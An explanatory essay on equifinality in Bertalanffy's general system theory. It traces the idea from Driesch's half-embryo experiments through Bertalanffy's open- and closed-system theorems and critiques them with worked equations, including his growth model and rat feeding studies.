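# Equifinality, open systems and Bertalanffy's general system theory

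## The puzzle from embryology and the vocabulary of open systems

A system shows equifinality when it can reach the same final state from different starting states and by different routes. The idea comes from embryology, and the Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy (1901–1972) gave it a general form. In *General System Theory*, von Bertalanffy (1968) argued that open systems such as living organisms have this property and that closed systems lack it. He made the contrast a leading example of general system theory, his project for a science of principles that hold for systems of any kind. Psychologists, hydrologists, archaeologists and management scholars have since adopted the word, often in senses of their own. The underlying question is whether something in the system is directed at the final state or whether the convergence simply follows from the way certain physical processes run.

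### Half an egg, a whole larva

In the spring of 1891, the German embryologist Hans Driesch was working at the zoological station in Naples, expecting to confirm a result of his colleague Wilhelm Roux. Three years earlier, Roux had taken frog embryos at the two-cell stage and killed one of the cells with a hot needle. The surviving cell grew into half an embryo. Roux concluded that each cell's fate was already fixed, so an embryo was a mosaic of independent parts. Driesch agreed, and thought separating the cells would be a cleaner test than killing one.

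Driesch put about a hundred two-celled sea-urchin embryos into a small glass vessel with a little sea water and shook it for about five minutes. According to Kearl, in *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development*, only about ten cells separated in each batch. After several rounds Driesch had about fifty, of which thirty survived the first divisions. They divided as half of a normal embryo would, which fit Roux's view. By the first evening, though, the rim of the half-globe had begun to bend inward, and the next morning a small but whole hollow ball of cells was swimming in the dish. It developed through the usual stages into a pluteus, the free-swimming larva of the sea urchin. Later work added the opposite case, in which two whole eggs fuse and produce a single normal individual.

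The larva from a half embryo has all its parts in the usual proportions, but it is smaller. Suzuki, Yaguchi and colleagues repeated the experiment with live imaging in a Japanese species and found that, at two early stages, a half embryo had half as many cells as an intact one (*Unraveling the regulative development and molecular mechanisms of identical sea urchin twins*, 2025). A half therefore makes the same kind of body with half the cells, and it reaches "the same final state" as a whole embryo only if "state" means the arrangement of the parts and leaves out their size. The pluteus is the stage the embryologist chose for the comparison, and it is not strictly final, since it later turns into an adult urchin.

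A halved embryo develops by a different route from an intact one. An intact embryo closes into a hollow ball as its cells divide. In the experiments of Suzuki and colleagues, the halves first spread into a flat plate, whose edges then rose into a cup and closed into a sphere. At that point the cells that mark the front end of the body lay almost next to the cells that mark the rear, so the main body axis had collapsed. Six hours later the two groups were at opposite poles again. When the researchers dyed the cells that normally form the front end, they found 79 per cent of them on the flank of the later embryo. The halves had rebuilt the axis with its front end in a new place, and the whole process took longer than in intact embryos.

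This capacity has limits, and embryos show equifinality only in certain species and after certain cuts. *Optimized protocols for generating half-sized embryos from separated first two blastomeres* describes a bulk method that yields thousands of separated urchin cells from one female. Between 60 and 90 per cent of them, depending on the batch, reach at least the stage at which the gut forms. Timoshina and Zaraisky (2026) point out in *Embryonic scaling* that splitting an eight-celled urchin embryo into its upper and lower tiers produces two pieces that do not behave as scaled-down wholes. In comb jellies, tusk shells and solitary sea squirts, substances that the mother lays down in the egg fix the fate of the cells early, and the embryos cannot compensate for lost cells.

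### Driesch's inference and Bertalanffy's alternative

Driesch first stated that life follows laws of its own in 1899, eight years after the experiment, according to the Psi Encyclopedia's *Hans Driesch*. He argued by elimination. If something physical inside the embryo builds the larva, he reasoned, it must be a machine in a broad sense, a definite three-dimensional arrangement of physical and chemical parts. But an experimenter can cut the early embryo in many places and still get a whole larva from the piece, so every such piece must contain the complete machine. The possible pieces overlap and vary in size, so each speck of the embryo would have to serve as a different component in countless machines at once. Driesch found this absurd and concluded that a non-physical factor directs development. He named it entelechy, after a term of Aristotle's. The doctrine that life depends on some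 such factor is called vitalism.

The argument is good against a fixed arrangement of parts but much weaker against a process in which the parts get their roles from one another as it unfolds. Driesch considered one such process, a chemical influence that spreads from a wound and fades with distance. He rejected it because he thought it would produce structures of normal size near each end of the fragment and nothing in the middle, never a small, correctly proportioned whole.

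The objection was serious, and biologists took most of a century to meet it. They now explain much of the body plan by gradients, in which a substance spreads from a source and cells take on different fates at different concentrations. Timoshina and Zaraisky acknowledge in their review that the classic mathematical models of such gradients do not keep a pattern in proportion when the size of the embryo changes. Something has to vary with size and adjust the gradient, and they identify candidates, including the enzymes Span and Bp10 in sea urchins. The half embryo's odd detour also depends on ordinary molecular processes. When Suzuki and colleagues gave half embryos a drug that blocks the assembly of actin, a protein that forms part of the cell's internal scaffolding, all of them stopped at the cup stage. Driesch had found something that the physics and chemistry he knew could not explain,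 and he took this to mean that no physics or chemistry could explain it.

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen described Driesch's error more exactly, remarking that Driesch had confused physics with the physics of closed systems. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) endorse this view in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, and Bertalanffy made the same diagnosis. This diagnosis depends on the assumption that closed systems cannot do what the embryo does, which needs to be tested separately.

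Bertalanffy nonetheless credited Driesch with bringing the concept of wholeness into science and with the most consistent critique of mechanism, according to *Ludwig von Bertalanffy's Organismic View on the Theory of Evolution* (Drack, 2015). He thought the vitalists had asked the right questions but gone outside science to answer them. The mechanists stayed within science, but they treated the organism as a sum of separate parts, and a list of chemical reactions does not explain why each reaction happens when and where it does, in a way that keeps the animal alive. A process in a machine-like structure follows a set path, Bertalanffy argued, so changing its start or course changes the result, which does not happen in the sea urchin. He wanted an explanation from physical law that relied on neither a guiding soul nor a fixed mechanism, and he called this programme organismic biology.

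Bertalanffy began his career in Vienna and wrote his early work in German, which according to Drack largely explains why it is so little known. He thought theoretical biology had to clarify the concepts and hypotheses of the science and find laws from which biologists could deduce their observations, as physicists do. His 1928 book, later translated as *Modern Theories of Development*, took up the first task for embryology by comparing the logic and evidence of rival theories, from crystal analogies to fields. In 1934 he published a mathematical model of animal growth that is still in use. Through the 1930s he also kept returning to the observation that a cell or a body keeps its composition nearly constant while its material is continually replaced.

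Bertalanffy combined these lines of work in a 1940 paper in *Die Naturwissenschaften*, whose title translates as "The organism considered as a physical system". It treats the organism as an open system in a steady state and derives equifinality from that. Bertalanffy had joined the Nazi party in 1938. He published the paper in German during the war, and later complained that it had remained almost unknown to British and American scientists. He first announced general system theory in 1945 and moved to North America after the war. In 1968, when he was at the University of Alberta, he had the 1940 paper translated in full for his book.

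Alan C. Burton also published the idea, in a 1939 paper in English that compared the properties of steady states with those of equilibria and applied the comparison to the behaviour of living things. Bertalanffy named this paper and his own as the original statement of the concept. *The Weather Factory* (Wiseman, 2023) describes Burton (1904–79) as a biophysicist. His doctoral work included the heating of salt solutions by microwaves, and he was at the University of Pennsylvania from 1934 to 1939, according to the Canadian Medical Hall of Fame (2021). Nothing in the record of his career suggests that he was arguing against vitalism. A physicist turned physiologist and a critic of embryological theory thus reached the same contrast within a year, which is some evidence that the contrast is real. In 1945 Burton went to the University of Western Ontario, where he founded a department of biophysics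 and where Bertalanffy came to lecture in the early 1960s.

### Systems and their states

A state is a description of a system at one moment that is complete enough to determine what happens next, given the outside conditions. The temperature is enough for a cup of coffee left on a table, and the amount of water is enough for a bath. Nobody can write a full description of an embryo, so any conclusion about it depends on which quantities the observer selects, as the example of the small larvae showed.

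Systems differ in what crosses their boundary. An isolated system exchanges neither matter nor energy with its surroundings. Coffee in a stoppered vacuum flask comes close to this for an hour or so. A closed system exchanges no matter but may exchange energy, like a sealed glass flask, which lets heat through but keeps matter in. An open system exchanges matter, and usually energy too. A bath with the tap running and the plug out is open, and so is an animal, because it takes in food.

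In a sealed glass flask, alcohol and acetic acid react to form water and an ester (the sort of compound that gives nail-polish remover its smell), and the ester and water react to form alcohol and acid again. Each ester molecule that forms uses up one acid molecule, so the combined number of acid and ester molecules never changes. That sum is a conserved quantity, a total that the system's own processes cannot alter. Total mass is another. A bath with the tap on and the plug out has no fixed total of water, because water flows in and out.

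In time the flask reaches equilibrium, the thermodynamic resting state, with no net flows and no capacity to do work. The molecules keep reacting, but ester forms as fast as it breaks down, so the amounts stay constant. A lidded cup of coffee is at equilibrium once it has cooled to room temperature. Bertalanffy compared equilibrium to a closed reservoir, which cannot drive a motor even if it holds a great deal of water.

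A steady state also stays constant, but matter or energy keeps flowing through it. Bertalanffy's German word for it, *Fliessgleichgewicht*, means something like "flowing balance". The bath shows how it comes about. Let the tap deliver *E* litres a minute, and let the drain remove a fixed fraction *k* of whatever water is in the bath, so that a fuller bath drains faster. If *Q* is the amount of water, then

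dQ/dt = E − kQ.

The left side is the rate at which the amount changes. It is zero when inflow equals outflow, which happens when *Q* = *E*/*k*. With a tap that gives 10 litres a minute and a drain that takes a tenth of the water each minute, the bath settles at 100 litres. After half an hour, it holds about 95 litres if it started empty and about 102 if it started with 150. Bertalanffy used the same equation to describe his simplest open chemical system, in which a reaction uses up the material instead of a drain removing it.

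A bath with the tap running and the drain open can hold steady at 100 litres, just as a bath with the tap off and the plug in does. The flowing bath empties if someone turns off the tap, but while the tap runs, the water can turn a small wheel under the drain. An organism, like the flowing bath, can do work because it stays away from equilibrium, and it has to eat to stay there. Bertalanffy noted that only slow reactions in an organism can remain in a steady state, while fast ones, such as the binding of oxygen to haemoglobin in the blood, reach equilibrium.

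An attractor is a state, or a set of states, toward which a system moves and to which it returns after small disturbances. The 100-litre level is an attractor of the running bath because the water returns to that level after someone scoops out a bucketful. The basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system ends at a given attractor. For the bath, that is every level from empty to the rim. Some systems have several attractors. A rocker switch comes to rest at "on" or "off", and the basin of "on" includes every position past the midpoint. Rubin and colleagues do not call the equilibria of closed systems attractors because, they argue, nothing keeps driving such a system toward a particular state. The definition used here does not require this driving, so room temperature counts as an attractor of the lidded cup, which returns to it after being warmed a little.

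This vocabulary does not fit the embryo quite as neatly as it fits a bath. Bertalanffy called the organism a steady state only to a first approximation, over short spans of adult life. He classed growth, ageing and embryonic development as slow changes of that state. The embryo, which started the discussion, is therefore one of the cases that the steady state describes least accurately.

His use of "closed" causes more trouble, because he defines it in two ways. In the 1940 paper a system is closed if no material enters or leaves it, which is the definition given above. In the later, more popular chapters of the same book, closed systems are those that physicists consider to be isolated from their environment. A closed system in the first sense can be in a steady state, but an isolated one cannot. A lidded pan on a low flame, for example, takes in no matter but can hold a constant temperature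 for as long as heat flows in below and out at the sides. Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, never falls in an isolated system, but it does fall in a sealed bottle of water when the water freezes, because the bottle gives off heat to the freezer. The 1940 paper does not separate the two cases, and defines the equilibrium of a closed system by both maximum entropy and minimum free energy (energy available for work). Maximum entropy is the criterion for an isolated system, and minimum free energy is the criterion for a closed one at constant temperature and pressure.

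From here on, "closed" has only its narrower meaning, that energy can cross the system's boundary but matter cannot. Where Bertalanffy used "closed" to mean that nothing crosses the boundary, this report uses "isolated".

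## Bertalanffy's definition of equifinality and its two theorems

Before 1940, several authors had tried to explain regulation in organisms as the approach to a very complicated equilibrium. Von Bertalanffy, who cites a 1927 attempt by the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, rejected the idea in principle because he held that a living body is in a steady state and not at equilibrium. To replace it, he had to show that steady states have a useful property that equilibria lack. His argument takes up about ten pages of the translated 1940 paper and consists of a general equation, a definition and two theorems, one for open systems and one for closed systems.

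### The general equation

Let *Q*ᵢ be the amount of the *i*-th element of a system at some point in space. It might be the concentration of a substance, or a quantity of energy. Bertalanffy writes its rate of change as

∂Qᵢ/∂t = Tᵢ + Pᵢ.

Here *T*ᵢ is the rate at which transport brings the element to that point, and *P*ᵢ is the rate at which it forms there, which is negative if it is being used up. For the population of a town, for example, *T* is arrivals minus departures, and *P* is births minus deaths. In a chemical system, *P* contains the reaction rates, and *T* often describes diffusion.

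This equation covers closed systems as well as open ones. Bertalanffy remarks that without *T* it reduces to the usual equations for reactions in a closed vessel, which is right if the vessel is well stirred. But when a drop of ink spreads through a sealed jar of still water, *T* is not zero inside the jar, although nothing enters or leaves. Whether a system is open depends on what happens at its boundary, which the general equation does not specify.

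A system that obeys the equation can do three things, according to Bertalanffy. Its elements can increase without limit, settle into a steady state or go through periodic cycles. He knew of no general test for which of these will happen. He therefore turned to the simplest case, in which *T* and *P* are linear (each rate is proportional to the amounts present, apart from any constant inflow) and do not change with time. Standard methods then give a solution in two parts:

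Qᵢ = Qᵢ₁(x, y, z) + Qᵢ₂(x, y, z, t).

The first part varies with position but not with time. The second part, usually called the transient, shrinks to zero over time, though Bertalanffy adds that this happens only "for certain relations between constants" and boundary conditions. Both theorems concern the first part, which remains once the transient has gone.

### What the definition covers

Bertalanffy calls a system equifinal in a given set of its elements if the initial conditions can change without changing the values those elements approach as time goes to infinity.

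Under this definition, a system can be equifinal in some respects and not in others. A halved sea-urchin embryo, for example, is equifinal in form but not in size. The definition also requires a limiting value, so it does not apply to a system that cycles forever and has no final state.

Bertalanffy does not specify which changes of initial conditions count. The sensible reading is that a system is equifinal over some range of initial conditions, and the widest such range is the basin of attraction. Almost every system would be equifinal if it only had to reach the same result after one change. Requiring the same result after every possible change would exclude a rocker switch merely because it has two attractors.

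In his informal descriptions Bertalanffy also speaks of reaching the same state "in different ways", but his formal definition mentions only different initial conditions. The difference matters little as long as the system's future depends only on its present state. A passing disturbance then amounts to a new initial condition. For example, scooping a bucketful of water out of a half-filled bath is equivalent to restarting it from a lower level. A lasting change in one of the rates, however, generally leads to a different steady state. Bertalanffy explicitly excluded systems whose behaviour also depends on their past, such as magnetised iron.

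### The theorem for open systems

The first theorem is that if an open system "of the kind discussed" reaches a steady state, the values in that state do not depend on the initial conditions. The proof is that nothing changes at the steady state, so *T*ᵢ + *P*ᵢ = 0, and the constant part *Q*ᵢ₁ must satisfy that equation. The initial conditions appear only in the transient, which vanishes. Bertalanffy conceded that he could not prove the result in general because he had no general criterion for the existence of a steady state. He instead offered special cases and cited a 1938 derivation for diffusion by the mathematical biologist Nicolas Rashevsky.

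His simplest special case is a tank with one substance, which obeys the same equation as the bath with its tap running, d*Q*/d*t* = *E* − *kQ*. Its solution is

Q(t) = E/k + (Q₀ − E/k)e^(−kt),

where *Q*₀ is the starting amount. The term *E*/*k* is the constant part, and the rest is the transient. Suppose *E* is 10 litres a minute and *k* is 0.5, which puts the steady level at 20 litres.

| Litres at the start | After 2 minutes | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | In the long run |
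|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.6 | 18.4 | 19.9 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 49.4 | 26.6 | 20.5 | 20 |

The runs come together because the drain removes the effect of the starting level. The tank that starts empty and the one that starts at 100 litres receive the same inflow, so the inflow cancels out of the difference between them. This difference, *D*, obeys d*D*/d*t* = −*kD*, and it falls from 100 litres to 37 after two minutes and to less than one after ten. The tap affects only the level at which the water ends. With the tap off, all the tanks would still end at the same level, because they would all empty. *Connectivity Properties*, a teaching page on models of this type, states that without inflow, any system in which every compartment has a path to the outside eventually empties.

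### The theorem for closed systems

Bertalanffy starts from the fact that a closed system has a conserved quantity *M*, such as mass or energy. If a change in the initial conditions alters *M*, the final amounts must add up to the new total, so at least one of them must be different. He concludes that a closed system cannot be equifinal "with regard to all" of its elements.

Suppose a sealed flask holds a substance A that turns into B with rate constant 2, while B turns back into A with rate constant 1. The amounts stop changing when 2*A* = *B*. If the flask contains 30 units in all, it ends with 10 of A and 20 of B. If it contains 60, it ends with 20 of A and 40 of B. The rate constants are the same in both cases, and the end states differ because the starting totals differ.

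The flask and the tank obey equations of the same form. Since *B* = *M* − *A*, the rate of change of A is −2*A* + (*M* − *A*), so

dA/dt = M − 3A.

This is the tank equation with *M* in place of *E* and 3 in place of *k*. The only mathematical difference is the source of the constant term. In the tank, it comes from the tap, whose flow is the same whatever the tank contained at first. In the flask, it is the amount the chemist put in, so it is part of the initial conditions.

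### A model with three substances

Bertalanffy wanted something closer to metabolism than a tank, and he constructed a system with three substances. The first enters from outside, and he suggests thinking of it as a simple sugar or an amino acid. It can turn reversibly into a second, such as starch or protein. It can also break down irreversibly into a third, a waste product, which then leaves. Let *X* be the concentration of the first substance outside the system, and let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be the concentrations inside. Then

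dx₁/dt = K₁(X − x₁) − k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ − k₃x₁

dx₂/dt = k₁x₁ − k₂x₂

dx₃/dt = k₃x₁ − K₂x₃.

The capital *K*s are constants for transport across the boundary, and the small *k*s are constants for reactions inside. In the steady state all three right-hand sides are zero. The second equation then gives *x*₂ = (*k*₁/*k*₂)*x*₁ and the third gives *x*₃ = (*k*₃/*K*₂)*x*₁. Adding the first two gives *x*₁ = *K*₁*X*/(*K*₁ + *k*₃). The three concentrations therefore stand in the ratio

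1 : k₁/k₂ : k₃/K₂,

which does not contain *X*. With *K*₁ = 1, *k*₁ = 2, *k*₂ = 1, *k*₃ = 1 and *K*₂ = 0.5, for example, an outside concentration of 10 leads to 5, 10 and 10 inside. Doubling the outside concentration leads to 10, 20 and 20. The amounts double and the proportions stay at 1 : 2 : 2.

Bertalanffy called this "self-regulation" and compared it to the way an organism keeps its composition as its food supply or size changes. Both his model and the sealed flask have this property. The flask holds twice as much B as A whether the total is 30 or 60. Bertalanffy knew that closed systems also have fixed ratios, but he pointed out that their ratios depend on an equilibrium of reversible reactions, while some of the reactions in his open model run only one way.

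Both systems have constant proportions because every rate is proportional to an amount, so doubling the supply doubles every final amount. If two molecules of the first substance had to meet to form one of the second, the rate would depend on *x*₁², and the ratio of *x*₂ to *x*₁ would rise with the inflow, even though the system was just as open. Constant proportions are distinct from equifinality. A system has constant proportions if the ratios of its final amounts do not depend on the supply, and it is equifinal if, at a given supply, the final amounts do not depend on what it contained at the start. Bertalanffy's model has both properties, but the flask is not equifinal because its final amounts depend on the starting total.

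### How much the open-system theorem assumes

Solving the flask's equation gives *A* = *M*/3 + (*A*₀ − *M*/3)e^(−3*t*), where *A*₀ is the starting amount of A. This solution has the form that the open-system theorem requires, a constant part plus a transient that dies away, but its final value *M*/3 depends on the initial conditions. The form alone is therefore not enough to prove the theorem. The constant part must also not depend on the starting state, and Bertalanffy assumes this in his notation by writing *Q*ᵢ₁ as a function of position alone. That assumption leaves little to prove, because if every run approaches the same constant values, the final values do not depend on where the run began.

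The theorem would be more informative if its premise could be checked without already knowing the outcome. Bertalanffy's treatment of linear systems nearly supplies such a premise. He writes the departure from the steady state as a sum of terms that grow or shrink as e^(*λt*), with one *λ* for each element. These terms all decay to zero only if every *λ* is negative or, if complex, has a negative real part. The tank has a single *λ* of −0.5. The three-substance model, with the numbers above, has values of about −0.44, −0.5 and −4.56. The sealed flask has −3 and 0, and the zero corresponds to the conserved total.

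For a large class of linear systems, the pattern of connections alone determines whether all transients die away. These are compartmental systems, in which material moves between well-mixed compartments and the total cannot increase without inflow. *State-feedback stabilization of multi-input compartmental systems*, by Valcher and Zorzan, gives the condition for the linear case: all transients die away if and only if every compartment has a path, direct or through other compartments, to an outflow. Bertalanffy's three-substance model meets this condition because the waste product leaves directly, the first substance can leak back out, and the stored substance can turn back into the first. But if *k*₂ is zero, storage is irreversible and the stored substance has no path to an outflow. It then accumulates without limit for as long as the inflow continues, and the system never reaches a steady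 state, although matter still crosses its boundary in both directions.

Some modern authors avoid this case by using a stricter definition of "open". *Information Content and Maximum Entropy of Compartmental Systems in Equilibrium* (Metzler and Sierra, 2025) calls a linear compartmental system open only if all the material that enters it eventually leaves. Such a system has exactly one steady state, fixed by the inflows and the rate constants. Under this definition, Bertalanffy's claim that open systems are equifinal is true of linear compartmental systems, but largely because the definition is stricter. Bertalanffy's own definition, which requires only an exchange of matter, is too weak to support the conclusion.

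### How much the closed-system theorem rules out

The closed-system theorem is sounder, because its main premise holds for real chemistry. Marehalli Srinivas, Esposito and Freitas (2025) emphasise in *Hypergraph-Based Models of Random Chemical Reaction Networks* that any physically consistent set of reactions in a closed vessel conserves mass. It may conserve other totals too. Energy, Bertalanffy's second example, is certain to stay constant only if the system is also isolated.

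However, the conclusion is narrower than it may look, because many changes in the starting state leave the total unchanged. A flask that starts with 30 units of A, one that starts with 30 units of B and one that starts with 15 of each all end with 10 of A and 20 of B. The flask is therefore equifinal for all starting mixtures with the same total. *Persistence and stability of a class of kinetic compartmental models* (2022) proves the same result for larger networks in which material can get from any compartment to any other. In these networks, each total has its own steady state, and every starting state with that total leads to it.

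The words "with regard to all" limit the theorem further. A change in the total must alter at least one final amount, but not necessarily all of them. For example, if B could not turn back into A, every flask would end with no A, whatever the total. Such a closed system is equifinal in A by Bertalanffy's definition.

The proof uses the flask's walls only to guarantee a conserved total, so it also applies to an open system that has one. In *Irreversible thermodynamics of open chemical networks I*, Polettini and Esposito (2014) work through a reaction network in which the surroundings hold two of five substances at fixed concentrations by supplying or removing molecules. Opening the network to one of these substances is enough to end the conservation of mass. Opening it to the second makes a steady flow through the network possible but removes no further conserved total. The amount of an enzyme-like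 molecule, counting both its free and bound forms, stays constant, so the network's final state depends on how much of it was there at the start.

### The later, looser version

Bertalanffy returned to equifinality in a 1955 article for general readers, which became the second chapter of *General System Theory*. There he uses "closed" to mean isolated, and writes that the final state of any closed system is "unequivocally determined by the initial conditions". In his two examples, the positions of the planets at one time determine their positions later, and the final concentrations in a chemical equilibrium depend on the initial ones. He writes that this is not true of open systems.

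These examples have little in common. The planets go on moving, so they have no final state in the sense of the 1940 definition. Two different starting arrangements of positions and velocities also cannot lead to the same arrangement at the same later time, because running Newton's equations backwards from the shared arrangement gives only one past. Different mixtures in a sealed flask do approach the same end state if they have the same total, so a difference in total is the only difference between starting states that lasts.

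"Determined" is also the wrong word for the contrast, because each starting level of the tank determines one definite final level too. The tank is equifinal because that final level is the same for every starting level.

Bertalanffy adds in the same passage that changing either the initial conditions or the process will change the final state of an isolated system. He contradicts this in a later chapter, where he notes that a catalyst speeds up a reaction without changing its equilibrium. He says the steady state of an open system, however, does depend on the catalysts present. In this respect, the equilibrium depends less on the process than the steady state does.

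At the end of the passage, Bertalanffy still says that open systems must show equifinality "insofar as they attain a steady state", and he repeats this condition in other chapters. But he no longer restricts the claim to systems "of the kind discussed", and without that restriction it is false for any open system whose starting point determines which of two steady states it reaches. He also drops the word "all" from the claim about closed systems, so the 1955 version rules out equifinality altogether, whereas the 1940 theorem ruled out only equifinality in every element at once.

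Zwick (1980), in *Closed Systems Also Show Equifinality*, cites four works published between 1968 and 1977 as examples of a claim common in the systems literature, that different starting states of a closed system always lead to different final states. Zwick thought the confusion went back to Bertalanffy's publications of 1940, 1950 and 1968, and argued that closed systems can be equifinal too. The 1940 paper is less to blame than the later writing, because its theorem about closed systems is correct for conserved mass as long as the word "all" is kept.

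## Growth to a fixed adult size as the worked biological case

Von Bertalanffy's theorem applies to an organism only where some quantity in it approaches a steady state, and his main example was body weight. Animals of one species tend to reach much the same adult weight even if they start at different sizes, fall ill or go hungry. In the 1940 paper, he used his 1934 growth equation to illustrate equifinality. Unlike the tank and the three-substance model, this equation describes real animals, so physiologists can test it.

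### Uptake through surfaces, breakdown throughout the body

The idea that an animal stops growing when its losses catch up with its gains predates Bertalanffy. The philosopher Herbert Spencer and the physiologist Claude Bernard held versions of it in the nineteenth century. In 1889 the biologists Patrick Geddes and John Arthur Thomson described growth as a balance between anabolism, the building of body substance, and catabolism, its breakdown. The German physiologist August Pütter first put the balance into mathematics in a 1920 essay on aquatic animals, according to *August Pütter (1879–1929) and the mechanistic origins of the temperature–size rule* (Müller and Koster, 2024).

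Pütter reasoned that an animal takes in oxygen and food through surfaces such as gills and gut, which grow with the square of its length. The tissue that breaks down fills a volume, which grows with the cube. An animal that doubles its length without changing shape therefore has four times the uptake and eight times the breakdown. Pütter had already reported that young scorpionfish have three times as much gill surface per unit of body mass as adults. He pictured the supply of nutrients inside the animal as a water barrel with an inflow and an outflow.

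Bertalanffy adopted this scheme and acknowledged its source. Kearney (2021), in *What is the status of metabolic theory one century after Pütter invented...*, judges his model a minor modification of Pütter's. If *w* is weight and the animal keeps its shape and density, its surface is proportional to *w*^(2/3), and

dw/dt = ηw^(2/3) − κw.

The constant η (eta) is the rate of building per unit of surface, and κ (kappa) is the fraction of the body that breaks down per unit of time.

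The equation becomes simpler in terms of the cube root of weight, *x* = *w*^(1/3), which is proportional to the animal's length. Since d*w*/d*t* = 3*x*² d*x*/d*t*, dividing both sides by 3*x*² gives

dx/dt = η/3 − (κ/3)x.

This is the equation of the tank, with η/3 as the inflow and κ/3 as the drain constant. Its solution is

x(t) = η/κ + (x₀ − η/κ)e^(−κt/3),

where *x*₀ is the cube root of the starting weight. The second term dies away, *x* approaches η/κ, and the weight approaches (η/κ)³ from any start above zero.

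Suppose that η is 3 and κ is 0.5, with weight in grams and time in weeks. An animal of 1 gram builds 3 grams a week and loses half a gram. At 64 grams it builds 48 and loses 32, and the difference of 16 grams a week is its fastest growth. At 216 grams it builds 108 and loses 108, so it stops growing. An animal that started at 343 grams would lose more than it built and would shrink.

| Grams at the start | After 6 weeks | After 12 weeks | After 24 weeks | In the long run |
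|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 151 | 206 | 216 |
| 64 | 146 | 188 | 212 | 216 |
| 343 | 258 | 231 | 218 | 216 |

The same result holds for exponents other than 2/3. If building rises as *w*^*a*, with 0 ≤ *a* < 1, the final weight is (η/κ)^(1/(1−*a*)), which still does not depend on the starting weight. With *a* = 3/4 and the same two constants, the final weight would be 1,296 grams.

At *a* = 1, however, there is no steady state. Building and breakdown both rise in proportion to weight, growth is exponential, and an animal that starts twice as heavy as another remains twice as heavy. Bertalanffy assigned insect larvae and land snails to this class because their respiration is proportional to their weight. They grow until metamorphosis or the season interrupts them. A caterpillar exchanges matter with its surroundings as a fish does, so openness alone cannot account for a fixed adult size.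 In this model, a fixed size depends on breakdown rising faster with weight than building does.

### Rats that recovered and rats that stayed small

As evidence from real animals, von Bertalanffy printed a graph of two growth curves for rats. One shows normal growth, and the other shows rats in which a vitamin deficiency stopped growth at the fiftieth day. After the experimenters restored the normal diet, these rats resumed growing and reached the normal final weight, but later than the others. The caption gives neither the number of animals nor the spread of their weights.

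Robert McCance and Elsie Widdowson, who worked on nutrition at Cambridge, got a different result around 1960 when they underfed rats much earlier in life. They redistributed newborn pups so that some mothers suckled three and others fifteen or more. After weaning at three weeks, every rat could eat as much as it liked, but those from the crowded litters remained smaller into adulthood.

Myron Winick and Adele Noble then directly compared the effects of underfeeding at different ages in a 1966 experiment. They restricted food for one group of rats from birth to 21 days, another from 21 to 42 days, and a third from 65 to 86 days, then fed them all normally. Only the third group recovered fully. The two younger groups ended with too few cells in many of their organs, whereas hunger in the older rats had mainly made the cells smaller, which food could reverse. Children who grow too little in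 their first two years also tend to become short adults, but many of them remain in the same poverty, so researchers cannot tell from their height whether the cause was early injury or continuing shortage.

If η and κ were constant, every one of these rats should have recovered. The cell counts suggest that early hunger changed the constants in those that did not. Growth also slows with age for reasons the equation omits, but a lack of time to recover would not explain why the oldest group, which had the least growing time left, recovered best. The change in the constants need not be large. Final weight is the cube of η/κ, so a 3.5 per cent fall in that ratio makes an adult 10 per cent lighter.

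In deriving his growth equation, Bertalanffy argued that age should not appear in it, because animals can reach the same final weight at different ages. This holds for rats whose growth is interrupted at day 50. When growth is interrupted in the first weeks, however, the outcome depends on the age at interruption, so age has to enter somewhere, if only through η and κ. Rat growth is therefore equifinal over a limited range of disturbances, and the equation does not show where that range ends.

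### Bertalanffy's two conditions

Von Bertalanffy warned that a formula with three or more adjustable constants can approximate almost any curve, and he called curve-fitting an "indoor sport". He said that a growth equation counts as verified only if independent experiments confirm its constants and it predicts facts nobody has yet observed.

Bertalanffy's own table for a species of sturgeon shows that a growth formula can fit the data well even when the fish have not reached the final size it predicts. Over 22 years the calculated lengths stay within 2.5 centimetres of the observed ones. But the formula gives a final length of 201 centimetres, and the oldest fish in the table measure 152, which corresponds to less than half the final weight, so the steady state is an extrapolation. *Metabolic scaling, von Bertalanffy growth and an exponent equation* (Krakovská, Stiefel and Hanel, 2026) uses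 the dwarf goby, a reef fish, as an example. Its calculated final length is 2.98 centimetres, and its maximum recorded length is 2.6, which it reaches at 99 days.

Bertalanffy's best evidence on the first condition concerned κ. In 1938 he calculated from growth curves that each day a rat should break down about 4.5 per cent of its body substance, and a human 1.165 grams of protein per kilogram of body weight. Measurements at the time, based on excreted nitrogen, gave far lower figures of about 0.3 per cent for the rat and 0.4 to 0.6 grams for humans. In 1949 David Sprinson and David Rittenberg fed subjects an amino acid labelled with heavy nitrogen, which let them follow protein that the body breaks down and rebuilds without excreting it. They obtained 4 per cent for the rat and 1.3 grams for humans. Bertalanffy had published his figures first, so the agreement also counts towards the second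 condition.

The match is less secure than it looks, because the rat's growth curve alone does not determine κ. Near the end of growth, the curve gives only the rate at which the remaining gap to adult size closes, which is κ(1 − *a*). Bertalanffy's 4.5 per cent assumes that *a* is 2/3. With *a* = 3/4, the same closing rate would give 6 per cent. He also took the figure only from growth above about 100 grams, because rats' growth pattern changes shortly before puberty and he needed separate constants for the two stretches.

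Much therefore depends on the exponent, and recent work has not found a single value for it. Renner-Martin, Brunner and colleagues (2018), in *On the exponent in the Von Bertalanffy growth model*, fitted the equation to 60 sets of growth data, 37 of them for fish. For 18 sets, any exponent from 0 to 0.99 fitted acceptably once they readjusted the other constants. In 13 sets, the calculated adult weight was at least 50% above the heaviest observed weight. Only 11 sets had no such problems, and their best exponents ranged from 0.14 to 0.94. The lowest came from a set of albino rat data for which the researchers could rule out 2/3, although a second set of rat data was compatible with 2/3.

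Bertalanffy based the exponent on metabolic measurements rather than curve-fitting alone. He argued that building tissue takes energy, so its rate should rise with weight in the same way as an animal's metabolic rate, which physiologists can measure separately. The exponent is then 2/3 for animals whose metabolic rate is proportional to surface area. But his own laboratory found that the metabolic exponent changes with muscular activity, feeding and season, so he chose the resting rate as the nearest approximation to the conditions under which animals grow. The zoologist Axel Hemmingsen objected in 1960 that Bertalanffy had shown the link between metabolism and growth in only a few repeatedly published examples, and Bertalanffy agreed that it needed many more.

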